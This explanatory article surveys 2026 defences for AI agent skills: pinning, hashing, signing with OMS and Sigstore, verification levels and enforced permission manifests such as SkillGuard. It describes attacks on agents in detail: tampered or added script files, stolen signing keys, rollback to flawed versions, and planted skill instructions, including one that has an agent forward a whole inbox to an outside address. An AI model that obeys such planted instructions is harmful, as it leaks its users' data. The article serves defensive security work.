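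The user or the user's employer can set a separate limit, *P*, on what they will allow. SkillFortify's version resolver includes such a limit. A skill then has to satisfy both parts of *A* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *P*. For release-notes, *P* might include the project folder, Git and the tracker, so a version that declared access to login keys would fail even if its declaration were accurate. An advance check still can't stop an operation that the analysis missed, which is a reason to enforce the limit while the agent works, as the permission manifests of June 2026 aim to do.

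## April and May 2026: pinning and signing skills

A scan or formal check covers only the files examined. The publisher may change them afterwards, or a harmful program may edit the installed copy. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, describe this as a gap between what reviewers approved and what the agent later loads. In spring 2026, GitHub began letting users pin a skill to one version, and NVIDIA began signing its own skills so that users could check who released them and whether they had changed.

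### Pinning with gh skill

GitHub added the gh skill command to its command-line program in April. It installs skills directly from GitHub repositories, and its pin option accepts either a release or a commit:

```
gh skill install example-team/skills release-notes --pin v1.3.0
gh skill install example-team/skills release-notes --pin 4e8a17c...
```

The first command relies on a tag, a label that a publisher attaches to a commit and can normally move to a different commit later. *You Can Now Distribute Agent Skills with the gh Command*, a walk-through for developers, therefore recommends the second form, which uses the commit's identifier, a hash. Publishers can also turn on immutable releases, and GitHub then stops everyone, including the repository's administrators, from changing a release after publication.

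Suppose an attacker takes over the account that publishes release-notes. The attacker can't change an immutable v1.3.0 but can publish a harmful v1.4.0. According to GitHub's *gh skill install*, users who don't specify a version get the latest tagged release, so new users would install v1.4.0 by default. Users who had pinned v1.3.0 would keep it, because gh skips pinned skills during updates.

Pinning a skill to an immutable release protects users from a takeover of the repository until they upgrade. GitHub calls these users "fully protected" against a takeover. The pin doesn't help if the release was harmful from the start, and it also keeps out security fixes. GitHub warns that it does not verify skills and that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts.

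### Source data that anyone can edit

When gh installs release-notes, it writes the skill's origin into the metadata field of SKILL.md:

```
metadata:
  github-repo: https://github.com/example-team/skills
  github-path: skills/release-notes
  github-ref: 4e8a17c...
  github-pinned: 4e8a17c...
  github-tree-sha: b90d52f...
```

The last line is Git's hash of the whole skill folder as it was in the publisher's repository, before gh added these lines. People and agents often copy skills from one project to another, so GitHub put the data inside the skill, where it gets copied too.

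But the record is ordinary text, and no signature protects it. Anyone who can edit SKILL.md can change the repository address so the next update comes from somewhere else. An attacker could also add a pin to keep a user on a version with a known flaw. If a colleague passes on an altered copy of release-notes with the original five lines in place, it still appears to come from example-team. GitHub's publishing command rejects skills that already contain these fields, but publishers don't have to use it, because gh can install a skill once it has been pushed to a public repository.

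The hash also offers less protection than it seems to, because gh doesn't rehash the installed files when it checks for updates. GitHub's *gh skill update* explains that the command compares the hash recorded in SKILL.md with the one in the publisher's repository. If malware alters the installed copy of collect.py, the two hashes still match, and gh reports that the skill is up to date. Forcing gh to download the skill again restores edited files but doesn't remove added ones.

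Vercel's skills command, the usual installer for skills.sh, stores its hashes in a separate file in the user's home folder, according to Mintlify. A copied skill therefore can't include a false record. But the command uses the hashes to find updates, and it ignores skills installed for a single project.

### Acting when an installed skill changes

Moltis, another program that runs agents, ties trust in a skill to a pinned commit. Moltis' *Third-Party Skills Security* describes three states for a skill, which starts as installed, becomes trusted when the user marks it as reviewed, and can then be enabled. Moltis records the commit that the user installed. If the local repository later moves to another commit, Moltis logs the change, marks every skill in the repository as untrusted, and disables them all until the user reviews them again.

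Disabling the skill is better than silently accepting an update, but the documented check covers only the current commit. If someone edits collect.py without committing the edit, the current commit stays the same, so the skill would apparently stay enabled.

Hashing the installed files again would catch the edit. On 5 December 2026, Workloft reported that it had pinned all 60 skills, plugins and local tool packages on the main computer that runs its agents. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a script that hashes every file each morning in about six seconds and sends an alert listing any changes. The script caught all ten cases the team planted, including an edit that kept the file's size and faked its timestamp. This isn't surprising, since a hash detects any change to a file. Workloft's existing configuration scan had missed all six changes the team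 tried on it.

The script doesn't judge whether a change is harmful. Workloft waits 14 days before it trusts a changed skill again, which gives other people time to discover a problem. The wait also delays urgent fixes, unless someone overrides it with a written reason. Because the script runs once a day, an agent could use an altered skill for most of a day before anyone heard about it.

SIGIL, a system by Shen and colleagues, instead checks each skill when it is loaded. A committee of auditors votes on each skill, and a registry stores the approved version in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. A loader then hashes the skill and compares the hash with that record before any of its text reaches the model. In tests, the loader caught every case of tampering on the user's computer. Lookups averaged 52 to 158 milliseconds, depending on the type of database. SIGIL depends on the AI provider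 making this loader the only way to load a skill, and on most of the committee, weighted by reputation, being honest.

### How NVIDIA signs a skill

None of these pins shows who made a skill. NVIDIA adopted a signature format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released for AI models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues designed the format to cover a whole set of files with one signature, as they explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). If NVIDIA published release-notes, the process would run as follows.

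1. The signing tool hashes every file in the folder and lists each path with its hash.
2. It signs the list with NVIDIA's private key.
3. It saves the list, the signature and the certificates needed to check them in a file called skill.oms.sig, at the top of the skill's folder.
4. On the user's computer, a verifier checks the signature against NVIDIA's root certificate, the one that the user has chosen to trust as a starting point.
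5. The verifier hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list.

The signed list for release-notes would be short:

```
SKILL.md              9f3a61...
skill-card.md         41be08...
scripts/collect.py    c07d95...
```

One signature over the list is safer than a separate signature for each file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that separate signatures let someone mix signed files that were never meant to work together. For example, an attacker could combine the current SKILL.md with an old, flawed collect.py.

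NVIDIA signs a skill only after it has scanned, reviewed and tested it. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* treats each step as a separate check, and the signature shows only whether the published folder is the one that NVIDIA reviewed. The signature covers the whole directory, but SkillSpector now scans only a selected part of each skill and leaves out the folders of test material, so a valid signature doesn't mean that NVIDIA scanned every signed file.

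The second file in the list is a skill card, a description of the skill that both people and programs can read. It lists the skill's owner, licence, purpose, dependencies, known risks and limitations. In NVIDIA's example, a developer uses the card to find out what a route-planning skill contacts besides its own service, but nothing forces the skill to behave as its card describes. NVIDIA also offers a tool that fills in all the required fields for a person to check. The signature on the folder shows that NVIDIA issued the card, so an outsider can't change it without detection.

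### Files outside the signature

NVIDIA's launch post and its catalogue both show a verification command with an option that ignores unsigned files. With this option, the verifier still checks every file on the signed list but accepts any others it finds in the folder. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* advises against using the option for production checks unless there is a documented reason to allow extra files.

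An extra file can be dangerous even if nothing in the signed skill mentions it, because when a script imports a module, Python looks first in the script's own folder. Suppose collect.py uses Python's standard json module to read the tracker's replies. If an attacker adds a file called json.py to the scripts folder, Python will run that file instead. Every signed file is intact, so the check passes, and the attacker's code runs with the user's rights.

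NVIDIA's catalogue nevertheless describes a successful check with this option as confirmation that nobody has modified the skill's contents since signing. That is true only for the signed files, not the whole folder. IBM's sample command for its signed models is stricter and ignores only two named Git paths.

Strict checking can also reject a legitimate copy. NVIDIA tells users to verify the final installed folder, but gh records the skill's source in SKILL.md during installation, which changes that file's hash. A signed skill should therefore fail NVIDIA's check after gh installs it, whichever option the user chooses. Users can verify a separate download before they run gh, but then no check covers the copy that the agent loads.

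### Where the root certificate comes from

NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the root certificate from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. An attacker who took over that repository could replace a skill, sign it with a new key and upload a matching root certificate. The signature check would then pass for anyone who followed the instructions from the beginning. It would fail only for users who had saved the genuine certificate before the attack and had not replaced it since.

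Getting the certificate through a second channel would help, because an attacker would then have to compromise both channels. NVIDIA's instructions for its signed AI models don't offer one either, since the models and the certificate both come from the company's NGC catalogue. NVIDIA does recommend checking the hash of the verification program, since a fake verifier can approve anything. A host could provide a second channel by including the root certificates of well-known publishers, as web browsers do for websites.

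### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

A publisher who signs with a conventional certificate may use the same private key for years and has to keep it secret the whole time. Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a free public signing service, was designed to avoid this. OMS supports both approaches.

To sign release-notes through Sigstore, the author logs in with an existing Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new public key to the account's name. The author's software signs the list of files, and a public log called Rekor records the signature. Nobody can remove entries from the log without detection. After the certificate expires, the log's timestamp still shows that the author signed while it was valid.

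A user who checks the skill has to state which account should have signed it and which company vouches for that account. The verifier compares both with the certificate, confirms that the signature is in the log, and then checks the files.

| | Long-lived key with a certificate | Sigstore |
| - | - | - |
| What the publisher protects | A private key, possibly for years | An account, or the automated process that signs releases |
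| What the user needs to know | The right root certificate | The right account name and provider |
| What a thief can do | Sign until users stop accepting the key | Sign for as long as the thief controls the account |
| How the publisher might notice | Somebody finds a signed skill that the publisher didn't make | An unexpected entry appears in the public log |

The log helps only if someone reads it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the verification program that NVIDIA recommends, asks signers to watch for unexpected uses of their name. A large company can automate this, but an amateur who publishes one skill probably won't.

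Many projects build and publish releases through automated workflows on services such as GitHub Actions. Sigstore can issue a certificate to the workflow itself, so no person has to handle a key. But Nesbitt (2026) warns in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that an attacker who compromises a workflow whose identity allows it to publish can use it to publish a malicious release.

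Comparing names is also easy to get wrong. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-64655* (2026) described a flaw in a different GitHub command, which verifies signed statements about software. The command treated the expected signer's name as a search pattern, in which a full stop matches any character, so an attacker who registered a suitable look-alike name could pass as the trusted signer. GitHub fixed the flaw in version 2.97.0. The gh skill command doesn't use this check.

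Sigstore seems the better default for small publishers of skills, who are unlikely to guard a key well for years. A company like NVIDIA already protects signing keys for other products, and its users need to know only one root certificate. In March 2026, Bhardwaj listed a Sigstore-like system for skills as future work, with public logs of each publication and evidence of how a skill was built.

### Why a signed skill may still be untrusted

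Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that a valid signature alone should not change what a host allows a skill to do. It shows that a signer endorsed the files, but doesn't establish that the skill behaves as it claims. Metere therefore treats a signed skill as untrusted code until somebody verifies its behaviour.

In his design, each skill has a signed manifest with five required fields: a classification label, a list of capabilities, the signer, a version number and a verification level. The host checks each manifest when it starts, before it reads any outside input.

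| Step | The host rejects the skill if |
| - | - |
| Read the manifest | A required field is missing or an unknown one is present |
| Find the signer | The signer isn't in the host's list of trusted keys |
| Check the signature | It doesn't match the manifest and content |
| Check the signer's clearance | The skill's classification is higher than this signer may approve |
| Check the user's clearance | The skill's classification is higher than this user may load |
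| Check the verification level | The signer has no authority to grant that level |
| Register the capabilities | The host can't pass them to the gate that controls the agent's actions |

Clearance comes from military security systems. A company might let a junior developer sign skills for public material but not skills that handle salaries. Most individual users don't need clearance.

The verification level matters more. At the lowest level, UNVERIFIED, a person has to approve every irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting a remote file. The host can take reversible actions, such as an undoable file edit, without approval. At DECLARED, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within its list of capabilities. At TESTED, the skill has also passed a trial with hostile agents. FORMAL requires a mathematical proof. From DECLARED upwards, irreversible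 actions that the manifest lists don't need approval either.

Metere argues for the levels on the grounds that if a host prompts users about everything, busy users approve everything, so the prompts protect nobody. But DECLARED weakens his main claim, because it is a signed statement that depends on the signer's reputation. If example-team had authority to grant that level, it could mark a harmful release-notes skill DECLARED and remove most of the prompts that might have exposed it. Metere is also inconsistent about undeclared actions. The gate refuses them in one passage but may prompt a person about them in another.

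#### Comparing the log with the world

To reach TESTED, a skill has to meet what Metere calls a biconditional correctness criterion. The host records the state of a set of files before and after a session, then compares the changes with its log of approved actions that were carried out. Changes and log entries must match one to one, with the same operation and target in each pair and nothing left unmatched.

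Suppose the user approves one action during a session with release-notes, which is to overwrite the file NOTES.md.

| What happened to the files | What the log records | Result |
| - | - | - |
| NOTES.md changed | Overwrote NOTES.md | Pass |
| NOTES.md changed and a settings file disappeared | Overwrote NOTES.md | Fail |
| Nothing changed | Overwrote NOTES.md | Fail |
| NOTES.md changed, but now contains a password | Overwrote NOTES.md | Pass |

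The last row passes because the criterion doesn't check what the agent wrote. It also misses theft that changes no files. A harmful collect.py could read a login key and send it through a channel the log doesn't cover, and the two records would still match. Metere acknowledges both limits and calls the criterion necessary but not sufficient for safety. The criterion shows whether the gate worked, so it is an odd basis for deciding that a skill needs less supervision.

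His tests support the narrower use. In 27,000 simulated sessions, the check passed every clean session and caught every planted fault. The planted faults were the same four kinds that the criterion catches by definition, so this mainly confirms that the code is correct. A second test used 9,724 messages written by ten families of language models, about half of them as attacks. A host with the check, a log and a scanner for sensitive data blocked 76.3% of the attacks and no legitimate messages. Adding a monitor of the agent's behaviour raised the share of attacks blocked to 80.2%, but also blocked 0.6% of legitimate messages. Metere attributes the misses to messages that contained no real attack, since the host caught every message that had the form of a planted fault.

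### Certificates for the agent

A host can also certify the agent and all its tools together. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) puts a hash of the agent's complete tool list, including each tool's version, code hash and permissions, into the agent's certificate. Before the agent can use a credential, a verifier hashes the current list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. If the agent has gained a web browser since certification, the hashes differ and the verifier refuses access.

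This detects the addition of a second skill, which a signature on release-notes can't detect because release-notes itself hasn't changed. But every routine update also invalidates the certificate, so somebody has to approve a new one. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the provider can change the code behind it without affecting the certificate.

### Four attacks on release-notes

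Suppose example-team signs release-notes in the OMS format, and its users already have the right root certificate. The table compares gh's update check with the two forms of signature check.

| Attack | gh with a pinned commit | Strict signature check | Check that ignores unsigned files |
| - | - | - | - |
| Someone changes one byte of the installed collect.py | Not detected | Fails | Fails |
| Someone adds json.py beside it | Not detected | Fails | Passes |
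| A thief signs a harmful v1.4.0 with the team's key | The user keeps the old version until upgrading | Passes | Passes |
| The team itself signs a harmful version | The user keeps whichever version they pinned | Passes | Passes |

By changing a single letter in the tracker's address, an attacker can make collect.py send the tracker's access token to a look-alike site. The altered script's hash no longer matches the one on the signed list, so both signature checks reject it, but only if they run after the edit. A user who verified the skill on Monday and never checked again wouldn't learn about an edit made on Tuesday.

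The added json.py shows why it matters which files a signature covers. In Metere's design, the signature covers the manifest, SKILL.md and the scripts it refers to. Nothing refers to json.py, so a host that followed this description literally might not detect it, but a strict OMS check would. Forcing gh to download the skill again would restore the original collect.py but leave json.py in the folder.

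A thief with the team's key can sign a harmful version, and anyone who relies on the signature will be misled because it is valid. Pinning is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the key. Users who pinned v1.3.0 have time to hear about the theft, while those who update automatically receive the harmful version. If the team had used Sigstore, the thief would have needed the team's account instead, and the public log would contain an entry that the team could recognise as false.

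Cryptography cannot solve the last case. If example-team decides to steal its users' passwords, its signature still correctly identifies example-team. This gives victims evidence and may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but an anonymous publisher can sign with a new account and then abandon it. Only checking what the skill does, or limiting what it can access, protects users from a dishonest signer. A signature also does not show whether a person or an agent wrote the skill. Separate records began to cover this during 2026.

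### Revocation, new keys and old versions

After a key is stolen, the team has to revoke it, which means telling its users' software to stop accepting it. A certificate authority can publish a list of revoked certificates or answer queries about individual ones, and short-lived certificates reduce the need for either. NVIDIA's verification instructions call for the skill, its signature and the root certificate, but include no step for checking revocation.

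Revoking a long-lived key also affects the legitimate skills it signed. If users reject every signature from the key, v1.3.0 fails verification along with the thief's v1.4.0. If they accept signatures from before the theft, they need a signing date that the thief couldn't forge, which Sigstore's log provides. A date the signer typed into the file doesn't help, because the thief can type an earlier one.

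Even quick revocation may not reach an agent that is already running. Metere's host checks signatures at startup and then locks its list of trusted keys until it restarts. He says the host should remove a skill at the next controlled action if the skill's signer is no longer trusted, but he leaves the details as an open problem. Moltis has an emergency switch that immediately disables every third-party skill. The switch needs no information about keys, so it also works when nobody yet knows which skill is to blame.

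If a root certificate certifies the keys that sign individual skills, the publisher can replace a signing key on schedule without asking users to do anything. Replacing the root is harder. If NVIDIA put a new root certificate in its repository, a careful user would see a changed certificate and skills that matched it. An attack on the repository would look the same, so NVIDIA would need to announce the change somewhere else or sign the new root with the old one. Signers who use Sigstore avoid most of this work because they use a new key for each signature, but users still need to know if the publisher moves to another account.

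An old version can be dangerous even if nobody has stolen anything. If v1.1.0 of release-notes accidentally printed the tracker's access token and v1.2.0 fixed the mistake, the signature on v1.1.0 would still be valid. An attacker who controls the download could offer v1.1.0 as the current version, and it would pass the signature check.

Metere's manifest has a version number that can only increase. A host rejects an older version if it has already received a newer one, which stops the attack on a computer that had v1.2.0. A new computer has received neither version, so it would accept v1.1.0. A registry could prevent this by signing a list of current versions and renewing it often, so that a host could detect an outdated list. Users who pin skills have to watch for security notices themselves, because a host can't easily tell whether they are keeping an old version out of caution or have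 forgotten about it.

### Who requires signatures in December 2026

NVIDIA's catalogue is the only sizeable public collection known to require signatures. According to NVIDIA, the daily process that copies skills into the catalogue drops any skill without a skill.oms.sig file. At one count the catalogue had 110 skills from 24 products. The rule applies only to what NVIDIA publishes. NVIDIA's quick-start command installs skills for Claude Code, Codex or Cursor through Vercel's installer, and users have to run a separate command to verify them.

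| Registry, installer or host | What it checks | Does it require a publisher's signature? |
| - | - | - |
| NVIDIA's catalogue | That a signature file and other documents are present | Yes, for listing, but not for installation |
| GitHub's gh skill | The recorded source and folder hash, to find updates | No |
| Vercel's skills command | The folder hash, to find updates | No |
| ClawHub | Scanner results | No known requirement |
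| Moltis | The pinned commit and the user's approval | No |
| enclawed, Metere's own host | The signature, clearances and verification level | Yes |

According to OpenClaw, ClawHub doesn't let publishers give their own skills topic labels such as "verified" or "trusted-publisher". The ban prevents false badges but doesn't prove who published a skill. One third-party skill listed on ClawHub lets users sign other skills and check them later. Users have to decide for themselves which keys to trust, and ClawHub has flagged the skill for review.

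The main obstacle is that the standard header still has no field for a signature, so hosts have no common place to look for one. NVIDIA's separate signature file needs no new field, but other hosts would have to agree on its format and on which root certificates to accept. They would also have to decide how to handle the huge number of unsigned skills. Rejecting them would leave users with very little to install, but users would soon ignore a warning that appeared on almost every skill.

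A registry could sign every skill itself without requiring anything from publishers. Nesbitt explains that such a signature shows only that a download matches what somebody uploaded. It protects against a tampered mirror, but the registry would also sign a harmful release that a thief uploaded with a stolen access token. Linux distributions such as Debian can promise more because they accept source code only from approved packagers and build the software on their own machines. A skill usually has nothing to build, so to make a similar promise, a registry would have to decide which publishers to approve.

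## June 2026: permission manifests enforced while the agent works

A signature shows who published the release-notes skill but doesn't limit what the skill can do. With a permission manifest, the publisher lists what the skill needs, and the host is supposed to block everything else while the agent works. In June 2026, researchers in Australia tested a complete system of this kind, SkillGuard, which reduced successful attacks by about a third.

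### What a full manifest states

The standard header's allowed-tools field can list Read, but that doesn't specify which files a skill may read. grith's *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell*, a September 2026 post from a company that sells a security layer for coding agents, sketches a more specific manifest. It lists the paths a skill may read and write, the programs it may start, the hosts it may contact and the secrets it may use. A full manifest also needs to list the agent's own tools, because the model can act through them without running a script.

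OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, last updated in April 2026, proposes one manifest for every host. In that format, release-notes might have the following:

```
name: release-notes
version: 1.3.0
platforms: [openclaw, claude, cursor, vscode]
description: "Drafts release notes from Git history and tracker tickets"
author:
  name: "Example Team"
  identity: "did:web:example.com"
  signing_key: "ed25519:..."
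permissions:
  files:
    read:
      - .git
    write:
      - NOTES.md
    deny_write:
      - SOUL.md
      - MEMORY.md
      - AGENTS.md
  network:
    allow:
      - tracker.example.com
    deny: "*"
  shell: true
  tools:
    - read_file
    - write_file
requires:
  binaries: [git, python3]
risk_tier: L1
scan_status:
  scanner: "skillspector@2.9.3"
  last_scanned: "2026-11-20"
  result: "pass"
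signature: "ed25519:..."
content_hash: "sha256:..."
```

The three files under `deny_write` hold an agent's lasting instructions and memories. If a harmful skill could write to them, it might keep influencing the agent after the user removed the skill.

The format handles network access well, with a list of permitted hosts and a ban on all others. It is weaker on programs. The `shell` field is either true or false, and release-notes needs true because the agent has to run collect.py, but that permits every other command as well. The `requires` section names Git and Python only as programs that the user must have installed. The format also has no field for secrets, so nothing records that collect.py uses the tracker's access token. Fields from grith's sketch would fill both gaps:

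```
process:
  spawn: [git, python3]
secrets:
  use: [TRACKER_TOKEN]
```

Paths are also hard to specify. OWASP wants explicit paths without wildcards, which suits a settings file in a known place. But a Git folder can contain thousands of files, and the release-notes author can't know where each user keeps a project. The format has no rule on whether naming a folder covers its contents. grith's version allows wildcards and a placeholder for the project folder.

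### Which fields anyone can check

A publisher can type anything into these fields. OWASP calls skill metadata attacker-controlled and gives the example of a skill that declares no network access while its script contacts an outside server. Hosts, registries and users can still check parts of a manifest against other evidence.

| Field | What someone can check | What remains a claim |
| - | - | - |
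| name, description | Whether the name matches the folder | That the skill does what the description promises |
| author, signature | Whether the holder of the listed key signed the manifest | That the key belongs to the named author, unless a trusted source confirms it |
| content_hash | Whether the files have changed | That the files are safe |
| permissions | Whether the skill stays within them, if the host enforces them | That the skill needs all of them |
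| requires | Whether the programs are installed | That the skill needs them |
| risk_tier | Whether it is plausible, given the permissions | The rating itself |
| scan_status | Whether a new scan gives the same result | That the earlier scan took place |

The risk tiers run from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive). The L1 in the example is only the author's opinion, and no rule requires a higher tier for a skill with shell access. OWASP describes the hash as covering the complete skill package, which includes the manifest itself, so the format also needs a rule for what the hash leaves out.

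### Whether any host enforces the format

No host is known to enforce the Universal Skill Format. A comment in the format lists OpenClaw, Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and VS Code as compatible, but Claude Code ignores header fields it doesn't recognise, and claude.ai's upload service rejects them. OWASP's own sample manifests for particular hosts name permissions differently from the format. Permission to read files is `filesystem:read` in the OpenClaw example and `read_files` in the Claude Code example.

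Codex briefly came close to enforcing its own optional list of permissions, which later could only add to a session's access. The list could cover files, the network and control of particular Mac applications, such as Notes, according to *feat(skills): add permission profiles from openai.yaml metadata*. Bolin's note on a change in late February 2026, *feat*, explains that Codex then ran a skill's scripts with exactly the permissions listed, even if the rest of the session had more, so an author could use the list to restrict a skill.

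An empty list produced a read-only sandbox until Chen (2026), in *chore*, made it equivalent to having no list. Codex also loaded a skill without its listed permissions if it couldn't parse the settings file, so a typing mistake could remove a restriction, as it can with Claude Code's disallowed-tools field.

### How SkillGuard works

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the permission system of Android phones. Each Android app has a manifest that lists the permissions it wants, and the phone enforces them. SkillGuard does the same for skills, using a vocabulary of 49 permissions for 21 kinds of object, in eight groups. The vocabulary doesn't depend on what a particular host calls its tools.

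| Group | What it protects | Example of a permission |
| - | - | - |
| Storage | Files | Delete a file |
| Code repository | Source code and commits | Push a commit to a server |
| Network | Web pages and outside services | Post data to a website |
| Execution | Containers, processes and interactive sessions | Start a process |
| Hardware | Camera, microphone, screen, keyboard and mouse | Capture the screen |
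| System | Shell profiles, environment variables, scheduled jobs and packages | Install a package |
| Secrets | Keys, tokens and certificates, wherever they are stored | Read a secret |
| Agent ecosystem | Tools, sub-agents, outside text and the permission rules themselves | Load outside text into the context window |

Each permission has a protection level. Most are "dangerous" or "system", some are "normal", and reading secrets has its own level, "redact". Two of the "normal" permissions look misclassified, because reading environment variables can expose access keys and fetching a web page can send data out.

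A SkillGuard manifest is a JSON file. For release-notes, part of it might look like this:

```
"permissions": [
  { "capability": "shell.execute",
    "effect": "confirm",
    "constraints": { "workspace_only": true } },
  { "capability": "commit.read",
    "effect": "allow" },
  { "capability": "external_api.call",
    "effect": "confirm" }
]
```

The effect can be allow, confirm (which prompts the user) or deny. Constraints can limit an entry to the project folder, certain paths or a set number of uses, or rule out commands that match a pattern.

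Skill authors don't have to write this file. Pan and colleagues' generator, SkillManifestGen, uses a language model to produce it from SKILL.md, without reading the scripts. The SKILL.md for release-notes doesn't mention the issue tracker, so the generated manifest would probably leave out `external_api.call`, and SkillGuard would then block the legitimate script.

#### A permitted call

SkillGuard runs through Claude Code's hooks, which let an outside program inspect each tool call before Claude Code carries it out. When a user asks for release notes, SkillGuard can therefore inspect each call, even if the manifest includes the tracker.

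1. When the model loads release-notes, SkillGuard adds the manifest's permissions to the session's list.
2. The model calls the Bash tool to run collect.py, and a hook passes the call to SkillGuard.
3. SkillGuard translates the call into `shell.execute` and finds the matching entry.
4. The entry's effect is confirm, so the user gets a prompt with three choices: allow once, allow for this session, or deny. The user allows it for the session.
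5. A small read-only agent examines the command and collect.py, and works out that they need to read commits and call an outside service.
6. SkillGuard checks both permissions against the session's list and prompts the user about the outside service. The user agrees, and the script runs.
7. SkillGuard logs the tool, the permission, the decision, the reason and the rule that applied.

Allowing an action for the session doesn't widen the entry. If it was limited to the project folder, the approval has the same limit.

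#### A refused call

In one test, Pan and colleagues used a skill for editing Word documents. It had to run scripts for its normal work, so its manifest included `shell.execute`. The test version also contained a planted script, file_backup.py, and an instruction to run it after each edit.

When the model tried to run file_backup.py, SkillGuard's read-only agent examined the script and found that it posted data to an outside server, which requires `web.post`. The manifest did not list `web.post`, so SkillGuard blocked the command before the script started. A rule that checked only the tool's name would have allowed the command, because the skill was allowed to run commands.

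SkillGuard denies by default, so an action goes ahead only if a manifest entry covers it. Pan and colleagues aren't fully consistent about this, since SkillGuard blocks undeclared actions in one passage and leaves the decision to the user in another. SkillGuard also blocks any command that the read-only agent fails to analyse.

This check still depends on a model's reading of a script. A script that downloads more code after it starts might pass, and SkillGuard checks tool calls, not what a script does while running. An operating-system sandbox would still restrict the running script, so SkillGuard and a sandbox work better together.

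Pan and colleagues also say that SkillGuard governs what a skill brings into the model's context. In the published design, this seems to be mainly a permission for loading outside text. SkillGuard's behaviour monitoring is mostly the log from step 7, which helps people reconstruct an attack. They suggest later using the same hooks to detect unusual sequences of actions.

### Coverage and generated manifests

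To test the vocabulary, Pan and colleagues sampled 315 skills from SkillsMP, five from each of its 63 categories. Two of the researchers marked every instruction to act on a particular resource, such as a file or a website. They found 424 mentions of such resources in 219 of the skills, and the vocabulary had a name for 423 of them (99.76%). The paper describes the one exception as a network policy in one place and as agent memory in another.

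This shows that the vocabulary is broad, but not that it is precise enough. For instance, it has a name for calling an outside service, but that name doesn't distinguish the team's tracker from a thief's server. The other 96 skills contained no explicit instruction of this kind. The count is based on the skills' instructions to the agent, so it may miss actions that occur only in their scripts.

The test of SkillManifestGen was smaller. It used 23 skills, for which two of the researchers wrote reference manifests with 171 permissions in total. The generator produced 194, of which 166 were correct. It missed 5 permissions and added 28 that the skills didn't need. Recall is the share of the reference permissions that the generator found, and F1 combines that with precision:

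```
Precision = 166 / 194 = 85.6%
Recall    = 166 / 171 = 97.1%
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 91.0%
```

Most of the manifests still needed editing, despite an F1 of 91%. Thirteen of the 23 had at least one unnecessary permission, and four lacked one that the skill needed, so between six and ten had exactly the right permissions.

The reference manifests also came from reading SKILL.md, so the score doesn't reflect permissions that only the scripts require. In one run, the agent edited a Word document correctly, but SkillGuard stopped it from saving the result. The script that repacked the document needed to start another program and may have needed to delete a file, but the generated manifest permitted neither.

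Pan and colleagues consider extra permissions the safer mistake, because they lead only to another prompt. But if the user approves that prompt out of habit, an unnecessary `web.post` permission can be used to send out documents.

### Why most successful attacks remained

The attack test used SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs clean skills with versions containing planted instructions. Some instructions blend into the skill's normal text (contextual), while others stand apart from it (obvious). The agent was Claude Code running Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each attack succeeded.

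| Type of attack | Attempts | Successes without SkillGuard | Successes with SkillGuard | Relative reduction |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Contextual | 139 | 45 (32.37%) | 32 (23.02%) | 29% |
| Obvious | 180 | 46 (25.56%) | 30 (16.67%) | 35% |

The model resisted most of the attacks even without SkillGuard. Adding SkillGuard cut the number of successful attacks by about a third, from 91 to 62.

According to Pan and colleagues, the attacks that got through typically needed only permissions the manifest already granted. In one, an altered email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding uses the same permissions as sending an ordinary email. A limit on the number of messages might have reduced the damage, but the developer of an email skill can't list every legitimate recipient in advance.

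The tests ran unattended, and SkillGuard automatically approved every action marked confirm, so the figures reflect a user who agrees to everything. A careful user might do better, for example by noticing the strange address. But the prompt that Pan and colleagues describe shows the tool's name, the permission, the source of the rule and a message, and may not show the recipient.

In another respect the test was generous to SkillGuard, which applied manifests generated from the clean skills to the altered versions. This represents an attacker who tampers with a skill after its permissions are set. A malicious publisher who writes the manifest would include `web.post`.

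The sample is also small. If SkillGuard had no effect and the runs were independent, a difference at least as large as the one for contextual attacks would still appear in about 8% of such tests. For obvious attacks, the figure is about 4%. Pan and colleagues tested only one model. Another model might resist more or fewer attacks by itself, which would leave SkillGuard a different set to stop.

SkillGuard interfered little with ordinary work. In 69 pairs of runs, the agent completed the user's task 60 times without SkillGuard and 59 times with it. With SkillGuard, the median run used 21% more tokens and took 21% less time. However, these runs all contained attacks, and an agent that SkillGuard blocks often stops early, so the time difference is weak evidence of speed with harmless skills.

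### Working out which skill caused an action

Android can tell which app opened the camera because each app normally runs in a separate process under its own user ID. Skills have no such separation. Their instructions share one context window, and the same model acts on all of them.

SkillGuard combines the permissions of all loaded skills into one list for the session and checks each call against that list. It could therefore still allow the attack that reads a password with a settings-checking skill and sends it through the tracker. Its log can show that a permission came from release-notes, but not whose instructions led the model to use it.

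According to *Agent IDE*, when a command started a program in a skill's scripts folder, Codex matched the program's path to the skill. In *app-server*, Chen added the location of the responsible SKILL.md to approval requests, so applications built on Codex could show users which skill a request came from. Path matching is reliable for scripts the agent starts directly, but it may fail when the agent runs a script through Python, because the program being started is then Python. It can't identify the skill when the model follows an instruction in SKILL.md using its own tools.

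grith is frank about the same gap in its own product. It monitors file and network access at the level of the operating system but sees only a Claude session, not the skill that the session is using. The company plans to attach the active skill's path and hash to each operation. That would help with scripts, but a model that has read two skills may act on both at once, and no log can cleanly divide the responsibility. Running each skill in a separate agent, with its own context and permissions, would avoid much of the problem. The user would then have to decide what those agents may pass to one another.

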